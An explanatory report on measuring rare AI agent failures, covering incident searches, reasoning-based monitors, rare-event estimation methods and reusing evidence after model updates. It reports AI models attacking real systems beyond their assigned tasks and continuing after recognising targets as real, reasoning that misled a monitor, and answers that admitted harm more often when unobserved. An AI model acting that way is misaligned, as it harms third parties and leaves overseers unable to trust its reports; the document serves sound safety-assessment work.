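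In September, Anthropic reported that the July search had missed a set of records. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, including training tasks, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million records for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

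| Search | Records | Rate by run | Rate by incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | 6, or 1 in 23,500 | 3, or 1 in 47,000 |
| September | about 481 million | 7, or 1 in 69 million | 4, or 1 in 120 million |

The incident rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, even though the number of known incidents rose. This happened because the second search added hundreds of millions of records in which this kind of failure was hardly possible.

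Even July's smaller total is a poor denominator, because a run could fail in this way only if the connection was open and the model came across a real target. If 1,000 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, the rate among them would be 6 in 1,000. The runs also involved different models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for the four runs against one organisation, and Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model accounted for one each. All three models ran without the safeguards of the released products, on exercises that asked them to attack something, so neither rate can predict how often Claude would do harm in a task such as processing invoices.

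Whether to count runs or incidents depends on the question. Like the attack on Hugging Face, the four runs against one organisation had a shared cause, so they count as roughly one observation of how often such situations arise. To estimate how a model behaves in such a situation, the company would count runs, including those in which the model stopped. A single run can still be misleading. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from a run in which the research model stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the record of that run, the model usually continued the attack.

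The second search was far more thorough, but its sensitivity is also uncertain. It found all four known incidents, which, like finding four out of four planted failures, shows only that its sensitivity is at least 47%, at 95% confidence. At 47% sensitivity, it would miss both of two further incidents 28% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, and a harmful action that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage. The result makes dozens of further similar incidents very unlikely, but one or two could remain.

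### Relying on the model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers or monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the three incidents from July. The monitor reads records after the model has acted, and Anthropic designed it mainly to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions.

The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and would probably have missed the incident. That reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

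By contrast, the monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases, though it would also have produced more false alarms.

Anthropic's investigators had also relied too heavily on Claude's written reasoning. In July they concluded that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. It had since shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions.

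Questioning the model has similar problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read.

Reasoning may also become less informative. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but disclosed that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the reasoning in this way. It then overhauled its training software to make a repeat less likely. OpenAI's Astra already reveals less of its reasoning than the model before it. Even so, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than newer methods, such as examining a model's internal activity, because researchers have more experience interpreting what models write.

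The invoice company should investigate a payment if the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but it shouldn't clear a payment just because the reasoning looks innocent. If the agent writes that a supplier confirmed its new account number, reviewers should look for the supplier's message and compare the number with the bank's record.

### Failure records that leave out the type

A vague record of a failure can make a later estimate too optimistic, even with conservative Bayesian inference.

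In the earlier example, one failure in 120,000 tasks reduced the company's guaranteed confidence in its agent to 23%. That calculation used only the fact that a failure had occurred. Suppose the failure was logged as an unauthorised payment rather than a disclosure. The company's prior belief is only about the total failure rate, so it is consistent with a prior under which good agents fail only through disclosures. Under this least favourable prior, a good agent would never have made the payment, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. If the company can also justify a belief that each type of failure has a rate of at least one in 20 million tasks, the guaranteed confidence is 12%. In both cases, the 23% calculated without the type of failure was too high, although it seemed cautious.

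Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found this effect in a hypothetical safety monitor for a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. As long as it has no failures, leaving the type of failure out of the data makes no difference. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type may need about 1,000 times as many further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence as one who knows only that a failure occurred. Under a weaker prior belief, no number of clean decisions is enough.

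The method is conservative only with respect to the evidence the assessor gives it. If the type of a past failure is lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. Their model assumes that the record correctly classifies each outcome as a success or a failure, so it does not account for failures that nobody noticed.

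## Estimating failure rates too low to sample directly

Some failures are so harmful that the company needs to know about them even if they would almost never turn up in a replay of its mail. Its limit of 1 in 100,000 covers failures of every kind, but it might tolerate only 1 in 10 million for the worst, such as sending every supplier's bank details to a stranger.

Measuring a rate takes far more trials than putting an upper bound on it. The random error in a count of k failures is about √k, so the company has to see about 100 failures to know the rate to within 10%. If each trial fails with probability p, that takes

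n ≈ 100 ÷ p

When p is 1 in 10 million, n is a billion trials, or about 1,370 years of the invoice agent's work. An upper bound equal to that rate requires 30 million trials with no failures.

Statisticians have three ways to estimate failure rates too low to sample directly. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting breaks a rare failure into stages that are each less rare. Tail extrapolation estimates the rate of rare failures from the worst results in a small sample. Researchers began applying these methods to language models only recently, and mostly to the narrow question of how often a model gives a bad answer to one fixed prompt. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a million harmless answers and then a harmful one.

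### Making failures common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, testers draw outputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts for less than one, in proportion to how much likelier the change made it:

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum, over all failures, of p(y) ÷ q(y)

Here N is the number of samples, p(y) is the probability that the model under assessment produces output y, and q(y) is the probability of y in the distribution the testers sampled from. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so testers can calculate both p(y) and q(y) by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in y.

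Suppose the real failure rate is 1 in 10 million and the sampling distribution makes every failing output a million times likelier. One sample in ten then fails, so testers see about 100 failures in 1,000 samples. Each failure counts as a millionth, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The random error is about 10%, and direct sampling would need about a billion samples to match it.

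The saving is this large only because every failure became likelier by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance of the estimate that amounts to

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) ÷ (r × N)

where r is the share of samples that fail and D measures how unevenly the sampling distribution raises the probabilities of different failures. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is zero. If some failures become much likelier and others do not, D can run into the hundreds of thousands.

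Yang and colleagues used an altered version of the model as the sampling distribution. They tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in up to 50 tokens of text. The researchers chose these events, which are not failures in any ordinary sense, because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately, down to one in a billion. The model assigns the word a probability at each step, so every sample is informative even if the word never appears.

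For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts, the researchers' method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Preparing the sampling distribution for a single word took another 38,400 samples, but when all computation was counted, the method still used about 950 times less than plain sampling. An earlier importance-sampling method, by Angell and colleagues, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

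The savings in computation shrank when the event could happen in more ways. For texts that had to contain three given words in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold after counting all the computation used. For the most common of these events, with a probability of 0.7%, the method needed nearly 150 times as much computation as plain sampling. An estimate within a factor of ten can separate 1 in 10 million from 1 in 10,000, but it can't show whether an agent's failure rate is just above or just below its limit.

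### Projecting back from one measurement

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a whole series of sampling distributions. The model under assessment is at one end, and failures become steadily more common along the series. Testers measure the failure rate at one point where failures are common, find out how steeply the rate is changing there, and project back to the model:

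rate for the model = rate at the measured point × e^(−slope × distance)

If the failure rate is 10% five steps away from the model, and each step back divides it by ten, the model's own rate is 1 in a million. This projection assumes that the rate keeps falling by the same factor all the way back. If each step actually divides the rate by eight, the model fails about three times in a million.

Estimating the slope would normally require measurements at several points. Reichherzer and colleagues show that the slope equals how fast an output's log-probability changes along the series, averaged over the failing outputs, so a single batch gives both the failure rate and the slope. They choose where to measure by scanning how far the outputs have drifted from the original model's, which doesn't require anyone to judge the outputs.

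They tested ALE on 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters. The failures were pieces of insecure code. For example, when asked to compare two secret tokens safely, the model wrote a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Using a single batch of 1,024 judged outputs per measuring point, ALE produced estimates within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of the 41 rates.

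Counting failures directly at such rates can take hundreds of thousands of judged outputs. Automatic checks judged the outputs here, but a company that needs a person to spend five minutes on each one would save years of work by estimating the rate instead. The estimate would have a larger error than a direct count. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, an error of up to a factor of three in either direction means a range from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 33,000.

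### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting uses the fact that a rare outcome usually takes several steps. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

where each pₖ is the share of samples that pass stage k after passing all the earlier ones. In the invoice example, the agent might accept a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details, look up the account, alter it, skip the confirmation call and release a payment. If 4% of runs pass each of these five stages, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 10 million.

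To estimate a very low failure rate, testers start 12,000 runs and keep the 480 or so that get through the first stage on the way to failure. They copy these runs until they have 12,000 again, let each copy continue separately, and repeat the process at the next stage. After five stages and 60,000 part-runs, the random error is about 10%, provided that copies of the same run soon diverge. Plain sampling would need a billion full runs to reach the same error.

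*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that doesn't need fixed stages. It pauses a set of half-written answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end badly. Groups that seem likely to fail get more copies and crowded groups get fewer, while each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 half-written answers look suspicious, giving them a combined weight of 0.01. The method makes 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.00002. If five copies fail and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

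All the text comes from the original model, and the estimate is right on average however the testers group the drafts, though bad grouping makes it noisier. In one test, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a continuation that a classifier scored as toxic. Grouping the drafts by their toxicity so far did worse than plain sampling, because early drafts contained few clues about whether they would become toxic. Grouping them first by the model's internal activity, and later by toxicity, cut the number of samples needed by about half.

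Liu and colleagues report that the average of 40 runs came within 4% of the reference rate of about 1 in 80,000. But that reference rate came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so it was uncertain by nearly 30%. The 40 runs used more than 570,000 samples in total, and the spread between single runs was larger than the rate itself. The researchers also tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests, but the failure rates in the main results were between 0.25% and 4%, high enough for plain sampling to measure.

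The method had its clearest advantage when the researchers changed the definition of the rare event after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold on another story and reused the old samples. The two importance-sampling methods they compared it with, which had concentrated on the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2%. If the invoice company later decides that a blocked payment should count as a failure, it could rescore such samples instead of collecting new ones.

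### From one prompt to many

A few of the invoice company's tasks can account for most of its agent's failures. If one invoice in 50,000 makes the agent fail half the time and the rest never cause a failure, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, exactly at the limit. If the company picks 1,000 invoices at random and measures the failure rate on each one perfectly, it still has a 98% chance of picking none that cause failures.

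Conversely, an overall failure rate can be accurate even when testing misses many of the prompts that occasionally fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 test prompts on the model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% whether they ran each prompt 5 times or 150 times. But of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in 5 runs, 790 produced at least one failure in 150 runs. Some of these may be false alarms, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers.

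Work on rare outputs across many prompts goes back to Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's 2024 paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token when inputs were drawn at random. Two of their methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced that token. A third split each recorded internal state of the model into two parts and recombined parts from different states, so 1,000 recorded states gave a million combinations. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

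Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, added a splitting method that also works on internal activity and compared it with the three earlier methods. They tested one-, two- and four-layer models, which are tiny by current standards, on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the two input searches often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. Both activity-based methods can also count internal states that no real text would produce.

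Which method comes out best depends on the cost of each kind of error. For a true rate q and an estimate p, Parulekar and Liu score the error as

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate. The scores are also weighted so that rarer events count equally. The rule is "proper", meaning that reporting an honest estimate gets the best expected score. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates are penalized about equally, and splitting did best or roughly tied for best at every model size. At α = 2, the penalty for guessing ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for guessing ten times too high, and recombination scored best because it erred on the high side. A company that fears approving a dangerous agent should probably prefer α = 2, but it should then expect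 to reject some good ones.

### Projecting from the worst prompts

Tail extrapolation looks at how quickly risk rises among the worst cases. In a simple version, testers estimate the failure probability of each prompt in a sample and fit a curve to the worst few:

share of prompts with a failure probability above x ≈ c ÷ xᵇ

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, 10 have a failure probability above 1 in a million and one has a probability above 1 in 100,000. Prompts with ten times the risk are ten times rarer, so b = 1. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will fail about 1% of the time. But if risk only triples with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst will fail about 1 time in 3,700. With so few prompts in the tail, we can hardly tell from the sample which forecast is right.

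Jones, Tong and colleagues apply extreme value theory, which is also used to estimate how high the worst flood in a century will be, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the method estimates the probability of a behaviour separately for many prompts, models how those probabilities are distributed, and projects from the riskiest prompts to the more extreme ones that would appear in a larger deployment.

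Unlike the other methods, this one forecasts what happens when an agent goes from a thousand tasks in a pilot to a million in use. It still needs a failure probability for each prompt, and measuring a probability of 1 in a million by plain sampling would take 100 million runs per prompt. Parulekar and Liu suggest that rare-event estimates could supply those probabilities, although any error in them would carry over into the forecast. A sample of ordinary invoices collected before fraudsters start writing to the agent also can't show how bad the worst fraudulent one will be.

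### Missing most of the failures without noticing

An estimate can be precise and badly wrong if the method never reaches one kind of failure. Suppose the invoice agent fails once in 10 million tasks, and 20% of its failures are wrong payments and 80% are leaks. The sampling distribution makes wrong payments 5 million times more likely but does not change the rate of leaks. In 1,000 samples, the testers see about 100 wrong payments and no leaks. They report a failure rate of 1 in 50 million, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

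The estimator is still unbiased. About one campaign in 12,500 would include a leak, which would count at full weight and raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000, and these rare high estimates make the average over all campaigns exactly right. By the variance formula, the true random error is about 89 times the failure rate, but the testers calculate a much smaller error because they use only the failures they saw, which all carried the same small weight.

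This happened in Reichherzer and colleagues' tests. On one programming task, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 12 in 100,000. Reweighting the amplified batch gave an estimate only about 1.3% as large, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of the directly counted rate. None of the failing programs from the direct count appeared in the batch. On another task, the reweighted estimate was 11 times too high, which can happen when a single rare failure accounts for most of the estimate.

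Yang and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own method. It searches for failures by following a signal that should rise as a failure gets closer. If the signal doesn't account for one way of failing, the rest of the method can't find those failures. They also monitor how even the weights are, but this can't reveal failures that never appear, because they have no weights. Splitting can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the runs that pass the first stage contains an unusual attachment that almost always leads to a wrong payment. These runs would raise the failure rate from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 240,000. But the later stages can only copy runs that survived the first, and with 480 survivors, there is about a 95% chance that none of them contains the attachment.

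Comparing methods that rest on different assumptions can help reveal bad estimates. On the programming task with 21 failures, ALE's projected estimate was only 31% too high, and the testers could have seen from the hundredfold gap between it and the reweighted estimate that something was wrong. But on a third set of failures, the projection and both reweighted estimates were too low by factors of 8 to 24, and comparing them would have given little warning because they agreed to within a factor of three.

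If a method relies on a guess about where failures occur, the failures it misses usually lower its estimate, so a very low result deserves more suspicion than a high one. Plain sampling requires no such guess, so under its usual assumptions the 3/n bound holds wherever the failures are.

### What the methods cover

| Method | What it covers | Must testers name the failure first? | What else it needs |
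|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative unalignment | One prompt | Yes | A signal that rises as the failure gets closer |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | One prompt in the tests, though the formulas allow a set | Yes | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |
| Weighted ensemble | One prompt | Yes, but testers can rescore the samples later | A way to sort half-written answers |
| Splitting on internal activity | A distribution of random inputs | Yes, as one particular token | The model's internal states |
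| Tail extrapolation | A distribution of prompts | Yes | A failure probability for each sampled prompt |

None of these tests covered whole agent runs. Yang and colleagues present their method as a step towards agents, but their longest outputs were 50 tokens. An agent handling a disputed invoice may write thousands, and importance sampling multiplies the weight by another ratio for each token. If the two distributions differ by only 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000.

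If an agent uses tools, testers who copy a run halfway through must also copy the simulated bank, the mailbox and any notes the agent has saved. Otherwise, a payment in one copy will affect the others. Importance sampling avoids copying, and the probabilities of the bank's responses cancel out of the weights if the bank responds to the same action in the same way under the original and sampling distributions.

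A company that rents its model usually can't see the model's internal states and may not get full token probabilities. The developer has both, so the company would have to ask it for the estimates and for enough detail to judge them: which failures the developer named, which prompts it used, and whether the method found known failures of each kind. The company could first compare the estimates with direct counts of more common failures, such as misread due dates. If the method misses a kind of failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, the company has little reason to trust its estimate for one that happens once in 10 million.

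## Reusing evidence after a model update

An agent's overall failure rate can change because the agent handles the same tasks differently or because it receives a different mix of tasks. Let wᵢ be the share of tasks of kind i and rᵢ the failure rate on that kind, with a prime marking the values after the change. Then

p′ − p = Σ wᵢ(r′ᵢ − rᵢ) + Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)r′ᵢ

The first sum is the effect of the agent and the second is the effect of the mix.

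In the earlier example, 99% of the invoice agent's tasks are routine payments, with one failure in a million, and 1% are requests to change bank details, with one failure in 2,000. Suppose an update halves the failure rate on routine payments but raises the rate on bank detail requests to one in 1,250. Over the same weeks, those requests grow from 1% to 2% of tasks.

| Version and mix | Failures per 100,000 tasks |
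|---|---|
| Old version, old mix | 0.60 |
| New version, old mix | 0.85 |
| New version, new mix | 1.65 |

The update adds 0.25 failures per 100,000 tasks, and the new task mix adds another 0.80. Records of live work would show only the combined increase. The new mix would have raised the old version's rate by 0.50, from 0.60 to 1.10. The increase is larger after the update because the update made the agent worse at the tasks that became more common.

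The company can isolate the effect of an update by giving both versions the same tasks. It should then compare them on each kind of task separately, because here the new version is safer on 99% of the work, but its overall failure rate on the old mix of tasks is about 40% higher.

### Too little time to test each version

The 60 days between updates are too short to show that any version is safe using its own data alone, since even 120,000 tasks with no failures give an upper bound of 2.5 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

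The company might instead ask only whether the new version is worse than the old one, but that takes even more data. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of tasks needed on each version is about

n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.64 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 100,000 tasks, n is about 1.9 million tasks for each version, or two and a half years of work. With only 120,000 tasks each, the old version would average 1.2 failures and the new one 2.4, and a standard test would detect the difference about one time in 30. The failure rate would have to rise about eightfold before the company had an 80% chance of detecting it.

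Simulation avoids the wait, since a hundred copies of the agent could run through 1.9 million simulated tasks in under ten days. Using the same tasks for both versions may reduce the number needed, because tasks that both versions fail are no evidence of which is worse. If the new version failed every task the old one failed and an equal number of others, about 670,000 tasks would be enough. Somebody would still have to find the 20 or so failures in the two sets of results, and the comparison would be only as accurate as the simulation.

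Companies that use the same agent could also pool their records of live work. Three companies of this size would complete 300,000 tasks in 50 days, ten days before the developer replaced the version they had tested.

### What proven-in-use arguments require

Engineers have rules for when such a service record counts as evidence. A proven-in-use argument claims that a product is safe enough because it has worked for a long time without dangerous failures. Manufacturers use it, for example, for components bought off the shelf or certified to a different standard. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the conditions for such an argument from a model of how software fails.

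In their model, the software contains fixed faults, and particular inputs trigger them. If the inputs arrive at random, each fault is rarely triggered, and the faults act independently, then the failures together arrive at random with a constant average rate. That constant rate is what lets an assessor treat past hours as evidence about future hours. It leads to three practical requirements:

1. The product must have worked in a typical environment, and all the copies whose records the assessor combines must be similar.
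2. Every failure must be observable, and somebody must record it.
3. Somebody must record all the time in use, including when a copy was out of service or withdrawn.

The invoice company's logs satisfy the third requirement. It is doubtful that they satisfy the second, because some wrong payments go unnoticed for months. The first requirement rules out combining evidence from before and after an update. Schäbe and Braband say that even a bug fix usually turns a component into a different one, and if they are right, replacing the model certainly does too.

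Schäbe and Braband reported in 2015 that IEC 61508 required 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure for the lowest of its four safety levels. For the two highest levels, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommended a million hours, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and documentation of even minor changes. An invoice agent that runs round the clock accumulates 1,440 hours between updates, so about 210 companies would have to use the same version to reach 300,000 hours. No version would reach two years' experience, regardless of how many companies used it, because each is replaced after 60 days.

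The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how little a shorter record can prove. It gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had completed around 50,000 treatments, which they count as operating hours, before the first overdose. One of the two faults behind the overdoses appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The fault had been there from the start, but some of the early treatments were given by operators who were too slow to trigger it.

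In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the usual practice of reusing either all the earlier evidence or none of it. Reusing the whole record may make assessors overconfident. Starting again from zero after every update is safe, but it wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

### Carrying confidence over to the new version

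A middle course is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. French railway law, for example, requires safety after a change to be "at least equivalent" to safety before it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody had defined this idea mathematically, although several industries relied on it. They express it as a probability c that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

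Suppose the company is 95% confident that the old version meets the limit and 90% confident that the update made it no worse. The new version must meet the limit if both beliefs are true. The company has a 5% doubt about the first belief and a 10% doubt about the second, and in the worst case these doubts never overlap, so they add up to 15%:

guaranteed confidence in the new version = 0.90 − 0.05 = 85%

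Each further update that the company is 90% sure about lowers its confidence by another ten percentage points, leaving 65% after three. The table also shows how much confidence the company keeps if it can treat the doubts as independent, and if it is 99% sure about each update.

| Number of updates | 90% sure of each | 90% sure, independent doubts | 99% sure of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 86% | 94% |
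| 3 | 65% | 69% | 92% |
| 6 (about a year) | 35% | 50% | 89% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 85% |

To still have 90% confidence after a year, the company would need to be about 99.2% sure of every update. These figures are minimums because the calculation leaves out cases where a good new version follows a bad old one. Such cases may occur, but their frequency can't be worked out from the two beliefs.

Testing the new version can restore some of the lost confidence, but only if the company believed that the old version's failure rate was below the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000. Conservative Bayesian inference cannot improve on a belief that only just meets the claim. Suppose the company was 95% sure that the old version failed at most once in a million tasks. After the update, it is at least 85% sure of this for the new version, and 120,000 tasks without a failure then guarantee 94% confidence that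 the new version meets the tolerable rate. Reaching 95% takes 134,000 such tasks, which would take a week longer than the version is in use. After three updates, reaching 95% takes 258,000 tasks.

Clean runs of the intermediate versions don't reduce that number. They raise confidence that those versions met the tolerable rate, but the calculation for the next version starts from the stricter rate of one in a million. In the worst case, an agent's failure rate is only slightly above the stricter rate, and a clean run doesn't distinguish it from an agent that meets that rate, because both would produce clean runs almost equally often.

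Littlewood and colleagues give an example using the expected failure probability, which is an average over all the failure rates the assessor considers possible. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 11%, because the assessor's combined 11% doubt could all fall on systems that fail every time. Ten tests without a failure lower this maximum to about 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to just above 0.1%. More testing cannot lower it below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that.

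Their results also show that using the old system's full distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one can make the new system look too reliable, even when the assessor is certain that it is no worse. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and the new system then handles 100,000 demands without a failure. Using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, but certainty that the new system is no worse guarantees only that the expected rate is at most 1 in 38,000. This is because the change might have turned terrible systems into mediocre ones and left good ones as they were. A mediocre system can survive a long test, so the clean run is weaker evidence of high reliability than that prior implies.

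### Where the 90% comes from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of anyone quantifying the belief that a new system was no worse than the old one. They suggest that programmers who fix a bug are more likely to help than harm, so 50% is a cautious figure for that belief. At 50%, the invoice company's guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 45% after one update and to zero after two.

They consider higher figures reasonable when engineers leave the old system in place and add a check that catches some of its failures. Even then, a new part that meets its specification can make the whole system worse if the specification is wrong about what the system needs. The invoice company could be highly confident in an update that added a filter to block payments to unlisted accounts, but it would be much less confident if the developer replaced the model with a faster one.

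The basis for the belief also affects how much the old version's record supports the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a case where the guaranteed confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without a failure. After that, further failure-free operation of the old version lowers the guaranteed confidence in the new one.

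This happens when the 90% refers to versions in general. Suppose a developer's old and new methods both produce versions of varying quality, and a randomly chosen new version has a 90% chance of being at least as safe as a randomly chosen old one. If the old version then turns out to be exceptionally safe, the new one is less likely to be as safe. In the worst case, the 10% of cases in which the new version is less safe are exactly the cases in which the old version was excellent.

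The problem disappears if the company can justify what Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call unconditional improvement. This means being 90% sure that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's failure rate turns out to be. An independent safety monitor can justify it, because the new system fails only on some of the tasks on which the old one failed, unless the designers made a mistake. With a very long clean record for the old version, the guaranteed confidence is then

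c(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ]

where ε is the strict failure rate that the company had some confidence the old version met, r is the tolerable rate, and n is the number of clean tasks by the new version. With c at 90%, ε at one in a million and r at 1 in 100,000, confidence is 90% on the day of the update and 96% after 120,000 clean tasks. That is what a company gets if it starts out 90% sure that the new version itself meets the strict rate, so even an unlimited record for the old version cannot push the starting confidence above c.

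A record of ordinary length helps less. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a numerical example in which a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car's summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this lower bound to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave updates to future work. A new model is probably harder to assess than a new season, because weather records show how often it rains in summer but nothing comparable describes a model before its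 release.

### Whether newer models are in fact no worse

If AI models reliably became safer with each release, the company could argue for a high c from experience. The broadest evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, and repeated the tests with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool faults.

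Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models estimated their average chance of being right more accurately, but on GAIA some of the most recent ones were worse than their predecessors at distinguishing their own successes from their failures.

Safety violations became much rarer, which supports the belief that updates help. But for every model, the most common violation in the customer-service tasks was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund or a charge. Another AI model judged the violations, and the study did not include deliberate attacks. The sample was also small for measuring rare failures. If a model had no violations in all 130 customer-service runs, and the runs were independent, the upper bound on its violation rate would still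 be 2.3%, or 2,300 times the invoice company's limit. A study of this size could show that a model had become much safer overall but miss a doubling in its rate of unauthorised payments.

The same experiments show why a version comparison needs a control. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of successful runs. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If two identical agents each succeed in 80% of attempts at a task, one attempt by each will give different results 32% of the time. A company that runs each version once could mistake that variation for an effect of the update. It should also run the old version a second time to measure how much the results differ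 without an update.

The choice of test can reverse the result. According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested in full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In OpenAI's own hacking test with planted targets, Sol attacked in more than half of the runs and Astra in none. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents is really a difference on particular tasks. Whether Astra is "no worse" than Sol has no single answer, so a company would have to check this separately for each kind of failure in its claim.

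Updates can also introduce failures that no earlier version had, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. A company that compares versions only on failures it already knows about will miss these.

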